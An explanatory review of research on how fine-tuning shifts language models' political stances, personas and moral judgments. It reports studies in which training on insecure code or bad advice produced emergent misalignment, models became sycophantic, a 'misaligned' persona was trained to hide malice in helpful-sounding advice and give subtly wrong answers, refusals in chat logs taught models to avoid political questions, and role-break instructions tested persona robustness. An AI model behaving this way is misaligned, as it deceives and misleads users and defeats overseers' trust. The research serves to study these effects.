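In the forced-choice test, the right-trained economics model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60%, and the left-trained model 84%. There is no figure for the untuned GPT-4.1, so the test shows how far apart the trained models are but not how far fine-tuning moved each one. The left- and right-trained models are 0.61 apart in forced choice and 0.36 apart in open-ended answers.

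On OpinionQA, right-leaning training lowered GPT-4.1's Democratic lean (its similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans) from +0.05 to +0.01, and left-leaning training raised it to +0.07. The scale explains much of why the two trained models are only 0.06 apart. A model's score cannot exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and Democrats and Republicans answer many survey questions alike, so even a model that copied the Democrats perfectly would get a modest score.

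The average also hides large differences between subjects. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained economics model scored +0.21 and the right-trained one −0.03. The models trained on music were even further apart, at +0.23 for the progressive fan and −0.23 for the conservative one. On race, and on trust in science, the two economics models scored almost the same.

Left-leaning training raised GPT-4.1's score because the model's similarity to Republicans fell from 0.662 to 0.628. Its similarity to Democrats also fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.701. Right-leaning training raised similarity to Republicans to 0.703 and left similarity to Democrats unchanged. A model can therefore become more partisan without resembling that party's voters more closely, which matters to anyone who wants a model that represents them.

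### Five examples in the prompt, and 200 generic ones in the file

If the examples only indicate who is speaking, putting a few of them in the prompt should have a similar effect to fine-tuning on them. The comparison with few-shot prompting showed that this is nearly true for economics. On the ten other categories, the results differed between the two directions.

Five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1 left by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.20 after fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it right by only about 0.01, compared with about 0.20 after fine-tuning. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved it slightly left (by 0.07 over five random draws of examples), while fine-tuning moved it right by about 0.3. The prompt also encouraged generalization by instructing the model to keep the same style, perspective and values across all topics.

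Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting can predict, with little compute, the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. Their results support this for left-leaning economics but hardly at all for right-leaning economics. The speaker explanation is consistent with this difference. In the invented example above, five answers would raise the economist's weight only from 10% to about 22%, and a model whose usual answers lean left needs more evidence to become a conservative than to become somewhat more progressive. But the explanation does not easily account for the prompted model answering as a conservative on economics but not on other topics. That looks more like holding an opinion on one subject than adopting a character, and fine-tuning evidently adds something that five examples do not.

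The same asymmetry appeared when the researchers mixed in 200 neutral examples about programming, productivity and household tasks. The left-leaning shift halved, from about +0.20 to +0.10, while the right-leaning one fell to −0.02. They attribute this to GPT-4.1's own leftward lean, which reinforces the left-leaning examples and counteracts the right-leaning ones.

It is less obvious why generic data helps, since instructions for organising files are compatible with any politics. But they are typical of the model's usual assistant, so on the speaker account each generic example is a small piece of evidence for that assistant and against the opinionated economist. Generic data would then be a useful precaution for a company that wants no political side effects, but an unreliable one, because half of the leftward shift remained. Chen and colleagues found that slanted examples still had an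 effect when diluted much more heavily, although they used 1,000 of them.

### A smaller shift on Gemma

The same training files had much less effect on Gemma-3 12B, whose open-ended answers moved by −0.04 and +0.09 after training on the two economics sets. The 50 workplace examples moved them by +0.05, a third of their effect on GPT-4.1.

The rightward figure is even weaker than it looks, because training on balanced economics answers also moved Gemma's open-ended score by −0.06. Compared with that control, training on right-leaning answers had no effect on the score. On forced-choice questions, left-coded picks fell by 0.18 after right-leaning training, compared with 0.07 after balanced training.

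Graham and colleagues fairly describe this as replicating the direction of the shift but not its size. This doesn't show that Gemma is harder to shift, because the two models were trained differently. Gemma was trained with LoRA in batches of 16 for eight passes, or about 100 updates on the economics file, while GPT-4.1 received 800. OpenAI does not publish exactly what its fine-tuning service does, so nobody can match the two training setups. Gemma's shift shrank when the researchers halved either the size of the LoRA add-on or the number of passes, which suggests that heavier training would have increased it.

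### Sports teams, bird names and insecure code

Other groups have found the same kind of spread from even less political material. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained on preferences between sports teams, and Graham and colleagues report that political beliefs shifted on unrelated topics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training on harmless data, such as outdated bird classifications, unexpectedly changed a model's apparent identity. Outdated classifications are typical of old books, so the speaker explanation would predict answers in the style of an earlier period.

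The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, without any comment or other text disclosing the flaw. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the training set held 6,000 examples, and that afterwards about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Later experiments used 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, 6,000 of risky financial advice and 6,000 of reckless sports advice.

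These sets are at least 30 times the size of the economics files, but that does not show that misalignment needs more data than a political shift, because these are just the sizes researchers happened to release. The examples also have to overcome safety training. When Graham and colleagues put five to ten insecure-code examples in GPT-4.1's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, they got almost no misaligned answers.

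How much fine-tuning affects other topics also depends on the method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while updating all the parameters made 0.3% misaligned. Training on openly bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even when they updated all the parameters.

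Their experiments also bear on whether a pre-existing character is responsible. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on misaligned and aligned answers as a direction representing the bad character. When they added this direction to another model that shared only the first model's pretraining, it gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% with a random direction. Removing the direction from a misaligned model cut its rate from 21% to 10%. The first effect is small and the second leaves about half the misaligned answers in place, so the direction is only part of the cause. Still, these results are some of the most direct evidence that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

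### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied whether the spread could be predicted without testing every subject. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, and they studied two, "unsafe" and "sycophantic". For the unsafe persona, they trained models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. They repeated this with five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and many settings, usually with about 2,000 examples.

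Plotted directly, such rates bend, because a rate cannot go above 100%. The researchers therefore converted each rate into a z-score, the position on a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. After this step the points fell close to a straight line:

z(outside) ≈ α + β × z(inside)

"Inside" is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, and "outside" is its rate on some other subject. The intercept α determines the outside rate when the inside rate is one half, and the slope β determines how quickly the outside rate rises with the inside rate.

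For Qwen2.5-7B trained on medical advice and tested on cybersecurity, the slope was about 0.77. The intercept has to come from the fitted data, but this example assumes it is −0.5. When 50% of the medical answers are unsafe, z(inside) is 0 and z(outside) is −0.5, so about 31% of the cybersecurity answers are unsafe. When 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, z(inside) is about 1 and z(outside) is −0.5 + 0.77 = 0.27, which gives a rate of about 61%. At 98%, z(inside) is about 2 and z(outside) is 1.04, which gives about 85%.

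For each pair of subjects, one line fit all five models reasonably well. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small) mostly moved a model along that line. Gentler training shifts views on other subjects less, but only because the model learns less from the training data. Adjusting these settings is therefore little help to someone trying to change one opinion and nothing else.

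To test the forecasts, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. The forecasts are therefore accurate enough to warn of a serious problem but can't rule out a small one. In 7 of the 50 unsafe-advice tests, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. The worst was for OLMo-3-7B trained on sports advice and tested on cooking, where the true rate hardly varied.

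The measured rate also depends heavily on the definition of "unsafe". The researchers' judge labelled 25.4% of about 547,000 answers unsafe, while 4.3% of the same answers were misaligned under the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues. The trends were linear under both definitions, so this pattern seems more robust than any particular rate.

The slope did depend on which layers were trained. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, between 28 and 64 in these models, and fine-tuning can update all or some of them. Updating only the last three gave a lower slope than updating only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice. In the Qwen example, updating the last three gave a slope of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for updating every layer. With the same assumed intercept, 98% inside would then mean about 76% outside instead of 85%.

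With the same intercept, a lower slope reduces the outside rate only when the inside rate is above 50%. Below that, z(inside) is negative, so a shallower line gives a slightly higher outside rate. Direct comparisons are consistent with this. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs with nearly equal inside rates and found a median difference of 2 percentage points in the outside rate between training the last three layers and the first three. Among pairs where at least half the inside answers were unsafe, training the last three layers lowered the outside rate by a median of 28 points.

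Flattering answers spread to other subjects at about the same rate at which they appeared in training, whichever layers were updated. Updating only certain layers may therefore limit the spread of some behaviours but not others, and nobody has yet shown whether it works for political stances. The economics models of Graham and colleagues would be a natural test, but their scores are averages of lean rather than rates of a behaviour, so they cannot be inserted directly into the formula.

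### A rival account: damage to the model's personas

The speaker explanation assumes that the model keeps its set of characters intact and only switches between them. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also weakens the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse.

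Researchers compared four large models in their original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code as a control. The models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times each, rating statements about matters such as fairness and authority from 0 to 5.

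After insecure-code training, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. The characters also became less consistent, with the stability of repeated answers (the inverse of their average spread) falling by an average of 75% across the four models. None of the models did clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still answered a simple lookup task perfectly, so the models had not just become worse at following instructions.

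A switch to a villainous character does not obviously predict this. A villain can hold nuanced and stable opinions, and the model should still be able to play the tour guide on request. Costa and Vicente object more specifically that the original models' care and fairness scores dropped when they were asked to play toxic characters, but those scores stayed high in most of the models trained on insecure code. The damaged models agreed strongly with nearly everything, unlike the original models playing toxic characters.

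The control results weaken this evidence somewhat. Training on secure code, which contains nothing harmful, reduced stability by 60%, so most of the loss comes with fine-tuning of any kind. For Qwen3, the only model whose internal activity was examined, the secure-code version also wrote less coherent open-ended answers than the insecure one. After insecure training, Qwen3's internal activity for different characters varied along fewer directions, about 10% fewer at the last layer, but the difference from the control averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers. Each condition had a single training run.

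Costa and Vicente say both can be true, and the two accounts may apply to different amounts of training data. For small political files, the evidence favours the account in which the model takes on a particular speaker's character. The economics models moved in opposite directions depending on the data and kept their mathematical ability. The right-leaning academic model entertained claims about race when they came in scholarly language but resisted conspiracy theories. That selectiveness fits a recognisable character, and would be unlikely in a model whose characters had merely blurred together. However, forced-choice results as far apart as 23% and 84% could partly reflect coarser answers, since a model that no longer gives moderate answers would also make lopsided picks.

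Costa and Vicente's questionnaire could test whether fine-tuning changes only a model's default speaker or something more. A model trained on 200 right-leaning economics answers could be asked to respond as a trade unionist. If it still plays the part convincingly, with graded and repeatable opinions, the training changed only the default speaker. If the trade unionist's answers have become erratic or drifted right, the training changed more than that.

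## Training a persona or a moral outlook on purpose

In most of the experiments so far, a model's character changed as a side effect of narrow training data. Some developers want to change it on purpose. A company may want an assistant that is candid and patient on every subject, and a hospital may want one that weighs patients' claims roughly as its community would. Both need the training to shape behaviour in situations the data doesn't cover, an effect that is a nuisance when the data is meant to teach only economics. An early attempt, from 2021, used 80 examples.

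### PALMS, 2021

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3 follow chosen positions on sensitive subjects. They picked eight categories, including health, relationships, politics and terrorism, and wrote a short position for each. The position on politics, for example, was that the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake. The training file contained 80 questions and answers written to follow these positions, but not the positions themselves.

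Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten addressed the categories in which GPT-3 had done worst. A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the examples herself, and the model reproduced the weaker prose of those examples. Published counts differ slightly. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives fewer than 100 examples, and the news site ForkLog reported 76 at the time.

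Training went through the file twice with four examples per update, for a total of only 40 updates. Solaiman and Dennison then asked the models 40 new questions, all on the sensitive subjects, and had human raters score from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the written position. The raters did not know which model had produced an answer. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the average score over the eight categories rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the trained one told the user to see a doctor and listed the usual treatments.

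That is a large rise for 80 examples, but part of it probably has little to do with values. GPT-3 was a base model, so it might continue a question as a blog post or a sermon would, and the training examples showed it how to give a sober answer. The control run does not rule this out, because it used 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, not questions with answers.

The differences between categories also suggest that tone affected the ratings. The four largest gains, from about 1.2 to 1.8 points, were in beauty and behaviour, health, politics and relationships, where the positions mostly ask for neutrality or caution. Gains were smaller where the positions ask the model to oppose something outright, and the rating on terrorism rose only from 3.26 to 3.47. The writer's guidelines asked for encyclopedic answers without feelings or subjectivity. A model that has learned that tone will do well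 on "Who is the most beautiful person?" and less well on questions where it ought to condemn something.

The same study found that about 60 examples were enough to teach the form of an answer, but it did not measure how many it takes to teach a position. Solaiman and Dennison trained the largest model on growing numbers of examples and saw their measures level off at around 60. They measured correct punctuation, whether the model answered the question, and whether its answers were as long as the training answers.

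Some of the other results are more reliable. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training file, so the effect extended well beyond the questions used in training. The trained model scored within 3% of the original on 18 tests of ability, and within 1% on 12 of them. Ratings improved more in larger models, so Solaiman and Dennison inferred that larger models should need fewer examples, although they trained every size on the same 80. They also suspected that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, and warned that the method might work less well for cultures that the data underrepresents.

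*PALMS* needed people at every stage, to write positions, outlines and answers and to rate the results. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) approved of this human involvement but noted that it took a lot of labour, time and money. Later work has used models to do most of the writing.

### Open Character Training: ten sentences by hand, thousands of transcripts by machine

Companies such as Anthropic train their assistants to have a particular character but don't publish the full procedure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open version. They trained three open-weight chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each of 11 personas. Eight mostly concern manner (sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic). The other three bear more directly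 on values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one is gentle and cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that sounds helpful.

Each persona starts from a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements that the researchers wrote by hand. The humorous constitution, for instance, includes the statement that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently.

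The next stage is distillation. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. Because both answer the same prompt, the responses differ mainly in character, but also in whatever else distinguishes GLM's writing from the student's.

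Some of the prompts came from LIMA, an existing dataset. The researchers also wrote several prompts for each statement in the constitution and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate many similar ones. They report that these tailored prompts greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

In the final stage, introspection, the distilled student writes its own training data. It answers each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. This gives 12,000 transcripts for each combination of model and persona. The student trains on them once with SFT, which takes 375 updates at 32 transcripts per update.

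The model writes about itself to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". It also listed eight guiding principles, but these only restated its constitution. Self-written biographies tend to be repetitive, and the researchers found that adding the more varied conversations improved the final model's answers.

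People supplied about ten sentences and a modest number of prompts per persona, and models wrote the rest. The human work was slightly greater than this suggests, because Maiya and colleagues revised the constitutions after testing early models. The ten sentences also depend on the teacher having learned how a sarcastic or loving assistant sounds. For a character absent from the teacher's training data, such as a member of a small religious order, ten sentences would probably have to contain far more information.

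### What character training changed

Maiya and colleagues measured the result with the revealed-preference test described in the first section, using pairs of traits drawn from a list of about 150 single words. From 25,000 judged replies, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used to rank chess players from the results of their games.

Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently. Qwen favoured methodical and formal traits, Llama more colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable and even anxious ones. After training on the loving constitution, the average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores also spread out, so each model's preferences for and against traits became stronger.

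Training also suppressed traits that the constitutions did not discuss. The flourishing and loving personas both became less arrogant, although the constitutions describe only the behaviour the researchers wanted. One would expect this if the examples select a recognisable character, since gentle people are rarely arrogant.

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen answers for all three student models, so some of their convergence may come from GLM's own habits. GLM also served as the judge, and it may be more likely than a human reader to classify its own version of "gentle" as gentle. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity and recommend human raters.

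They also tested whether the models keep their personas when told to drop them. They took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions meant to break the role, such as telling the model to ignore any notion of role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. When the persona came only from a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the models often fell back into the usual helpful-assistant style. Activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity as it answers, was much more robust for Llama and Gemma but poor for Qwen. Fine-tuning was the most robust on average, and the full procedure did better than distillation alone.

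A persona can also weaken when the conversation already contains text in another voice. To test this, the researchers let the original, untrained model give the first answer and then asked the trained one to "Tell me more". The classifier tried to recognise the persona in the second answer. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after distillation alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after introspection. The 12,000 transcripts clearly helped, but the researchers did not vary their number, so 2,000 might have done as well.

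These tests show that training changed the model's default character. Telling the model to be its real self has little effect because it now produces the persona when it has no instructions. The tests are weaker evidence about values. The classifier had to tell 11 personas apart, and it could recognize some by style alone, such as rhyme or repeated apologies, whatever opinions the reply contained. An average over all 11 personas is also little evidence of how firmly the loving or flourishing model would hold to a moral position when a user argued against it.

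Training had a modest effect on ability. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on the three value-related personas and concluded that only the misaligned one lost ground notably. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% with that persona, compared with 64.1% for flourishing and 65.3% for loving. Some of the loss is deliberate, since the misaligned constitution calls for subtly wrong answers. (Emergent misalignment, by contrast, appears without anyone asking for it.)

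The conclusion is slightly too favorable to the benign personas. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, dropped from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are about 1 point, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma's scores rose slightly, so the method does not always lower scores on this test, but Qwen's drop is still a problem for an assistant meant to tell hard truths.

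### Learning from a population's decisions

A developer can describe a persona, but moral judgment is harder to specify because people disagree and may not be able to state the rule they follow. One solution is to train directly on their decisions. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, did this with a choice between two patients who need the only available kidney, each described by age, drinking habit and number of dependents.

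The study first compared untuned models with people on 14 choices between patients. People went against the majority view 17.3% of the time, while the eight models tabulated did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. The models generally shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They matched people less reliably on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

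The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models with LoRA on an existing dataset in which 132 people each made 40 decisions. One version of the data offered only a choice between two patients, and another also allowed a coin flip. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 examples in total, and used the last ten to test how often each model predicted the person's actual decision.

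| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the untuned models predicted these people's choices barely better than chance. Training added 15 to 19 percentage points. The pattern to learn was simple enough that a decision tree (last row), a small program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the patients' attributes, did about as well as the best language model after learning from the same data. Neither could reach perfect accuracy, because the prompt describes the two patients but not the person deciding, and different people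 make different choices.

The models' preferences about drinking and dependents changed most visibly. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did, but afterwards they did so about as often as people. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents.

Indecision was harder to teach. None of the untuned models chose the coin flip, but after training they all did in a substantial share of cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the human had made a firm choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had chosen to flip. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since one person may hesitate where another does not, but the models seem to have learned that people sometimes hesitate without learning much about when.

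Dickerson and colleagues suggest that better results may need a training objective that matches the whole distribution of human choices instead of individual answers. They also note that their scenarios leave out the medical and legal constraints on real allocation, that their participants came mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that the wording of a question can affect both people and models.

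### Training toward a named moral theory

A developer could train a model to reason by a particular moral theory instead of copying a population. An and Du (2025) tried this in *MoralReason* with utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much good it produces; deontology, which judges it by duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which judges it by the character it expresses. They note that few researchers had tried to steer a model's moral decisions.

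An and Du took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide each one under three moral theories. They kept the 171 on which its answers differed between theories. In one, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two theories forbid it. For each theory, they trained a separate copy of the small model Qwen3-4B on 119 of these dilemmas with GRPO, after a short round of SFT to teach it the format, and tested it on 50 others.

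The scoring rule gave 3 points for the option that fits the theory, subtracted 1 for the other option, and subtracted 3 for an unclear answer. It also added 0.3 points for each word used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. A reply that chose the utilitarian option and used four listed words would earn 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 points. The same reasoning followed by the other option would earn only 0.2, so a model could not score well on vocabulary alone.

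The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 by halfway through training, then fell. Training on virtue ethics did not raise that score above its starting value of 0.586, and An and Du attribute this to the model's existing lean toward virtue ethics.

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. An and Du calculate the model's agreement with each theory, s, and convert the three values into shares that sum to 1:

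score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

The sum is over all three theories g, and a small τ exaggerates the differences between them. If τ were 0.1, agreement of 80% with utilitarianism, 38% with deontology and 42% with virtue ethics would give a utilitarian score of 0.964. The shift is real, but it is smaller in agreement rates than the score suggests. The reported scores are also the best that each model reached on the test dilemmas during training, which inflates them slightly.

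A model could also score well on the dilemmas where the theories disagree by learning to prefer the second option. By Claude's labels, the first of the two options is the deontological choice in about 75% of the dilemmas and the utilitarian choice in about 59%, so the utilitarian answer tends to come second when the theories disagree. A test with the options in shuffled order would show how much of the gain depends on option order.

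The training examples can come from a formula instead of a judge. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on decisions in a single economic game. The correct answers came from two equations, one for a player who cares only about their own payoff and one for a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Such data is consistent and easy to produce, but the method only works for problems that someone can write as an equation.

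The content of each example also seems to matter. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA to predict ethical judgments. The model did better in every setting when its examples also named the moral foundation involved, such as fairness or loyalty. Adding these labels may be one way to get better results from a small dataset.

Ordinary post-training can also change a model's moral outlook unintentionally. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared public versions of four models before and after the DPO stage of their post-training. DPO generally made the larger models' reasoning more deontological, but it made all the models more inclined to save the larger group of people, which is closer to a utilitarian verdict. Because the reasoning and the choices moved in different directions, testing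 only one would have been misleading.

### Changing one verdict at a time

Model editing is more precise, and is meant to change a single association and leave everything else alone. Researchers developed it for facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied it to moral judgments, in work done mainly in 2024. Its dataset has more than 1,200 edits spread over deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics, which emphasises relationships and the needs of others. GPT-4 wrote most of the material. Each edit replaces the usual verdict on an action with an unusual one. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam shows from "dishonesty" to "creativity".

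They tested five methods, mostly on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Their version of ordinary fine-tuning updated one layer. LoRA trained its usual small set of added parameters. ROME writes a small change directly into the parameters that link a subject to what the model says about it. SERAC leaves the model unchanged and sends questions that match an edit to a small separate model, and IKE puts demonstrations of the edit in the prompt.

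The table shows averages over the four ethical frameworks, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Reworded action" means the test used different words for the same act, such as "committing academic dishonesty" for cheating. "Reworded link" means only the verb changed, such as from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies".

| Method | The edited sentence | Reworded action | Reworded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
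| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

LoRA was best at applying the new verdict to reworded sentences. ROME did badly when the action was reworded, because it ties the edit to the original words for the action. Ripa and Davies take LoRA's advantage as a hint that a model's moral judgments are less localised than its facts. The poor result for one-layer fine-tuning fits that reading, though it could also come from their use of default settings for every method.

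Ripa and Davies also checked neighbouring cases, in which the verdict on a similar act should stay the same, and found almost no change with any method. This is weak evidence that the edits don't affect similar cases. Their first measure gave identical results for every method, so they replaced it with the change in the probability of particular words. But a word like "creativity" may be so unlikely in most of these sentences that its probability stays close to zero regardless of the edit. Ripa and Davies also consider the check limited.

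The tests of carry-over covered only simple paraphrases, so they do not show whether a model that considers cheating on an exam creative would also excuse plagiarism or padding a CV. A person who changed their mind about cheating would probably see those differently too, and such related cases matter to anyone who wants to change a model's outlook.

### Example counts, and the gaps in the evidence

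The table lists the main projects. Their example counts are hard to compare because one example may be a 300-word answer, a single choice between two patients or a short phrase.

| Study | Target | Training examples | Who produced them | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Positions in eight categories | 80 questions and answers | A hired writer | GPT-3, 125 million to 175 billion parameters |
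| Maiya and colleagues | One of 11 personas | 12,000 transcripts, after DPO on pairs | Models, from about ten handwritten sentences | Three of 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Dickerson and colleagues | A population's choices | 3,960 decisions | 132 people | Four of 4 to 27 billion parameters |
| An and Du | A moral theory | 119 dilemmas | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-4B |
| Ripa and Davies | A single verdict | One sentence per edit | GPT-4 | Mainly GPT-2 XL |

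Avoiding fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce the need for data. *Where Paths Split* (2026) steers moral reasoning by intervening in a model's internal activity. To find where to intervene, it used 18,200 deontological and 13,700 utilitarian examples from a public dataset, over a hundred times as many as An and Du trained on. These figures reflect how much data was available, and fewer examples might have been enough.

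Chen and colleagues varied the number of political examples from 100 to 1,000 and showed where the effect leveled off. Dickerson and colleagues and An and Du each tested only one dataset size, so their results do not show whether 400 kidney decisions would have worked as well as 3,960, or whether 1,000 dilemmas would have made the deontological model succeed.

The closest thing to such a curve for human choices comes from general psychology. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned models on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, and on a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of that data. They measured each model's loss on people's real choices, where lower is better. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, successive doublings of the data lowered the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Fine-tuning on all the data lowered it by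 0.138 in total, and about two-thirds of that gain was already present with the smallest subset.

This flattening is similar to what Chen and colleagues found, but the smallest subset still held roughly 670,000 choices, about 170 times as many as the kidney file. The experiments include gambling and memory tasks, so the curve is at best a loose guide to moral judgment.

Moral research also lacks a measure as widely used as the left-right score. Political studies can compare a model's answers with survey answers from Democrats and Republicans, while An and Du rely on one model to predict what a utilitarian would do. Moral verdicts can also change when a dilemma is reworded, which makes a small shift hard to distinguish from noise.

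The largest gap in this evidence is whether training on one subject changes a model's values on others. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics and tested it on ten other subjects, but Dickerson and colleagues both trained and tested on kidney allocation, and An and Du took their 50 test dilemmas from the same collection as the 119 in training. These results don't yet show whether a model that has learned a community's views on kidney allocation would also allocate ventilators or hospital beds differently, or judge a lie more harshly.

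## How the training method changes the result, and what reverses it

Most of the political experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which developers often follow with preference training. Training on the same opinions can produce different stances depending on the method. The method also determines how easily later training can undo the change.

### Stances settle during supervised training

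Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout post-training to see when stances changed. They started from four base models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion. They asked each saved copy the 550 questions described in the first section and averaged the judge's probabilities for "support", "neutral" and "oppose" on each topic.

They then calculated two numbers for each stage of training. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities from the start of the stage to its end, so a rise in support for immigration from 0.2 to 0.5 is a drift of +0.3. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's updates that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the probability came that close after a tenth of the stage's updates.

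The SFT experiments used two public datasets that weren't designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca raised its neutral share by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15.

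The models picked up the slant of their training data. Among examples related to the test topics, GPT-4o labelled 72% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's replies. A company that fine-tunes on old chat logs may therefore unintentionally teach its model to avoid political questions.

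The WildChat run used 128 examples per update and saved the first copy of the model after 500 updates, or 64,000 conversations. That is about 8% of the training, so a drift time of 0.09 is close to the shortest the experiment could detect, and the shift may have happened much sooner.

### Preference pairs that differ in style or in opinion

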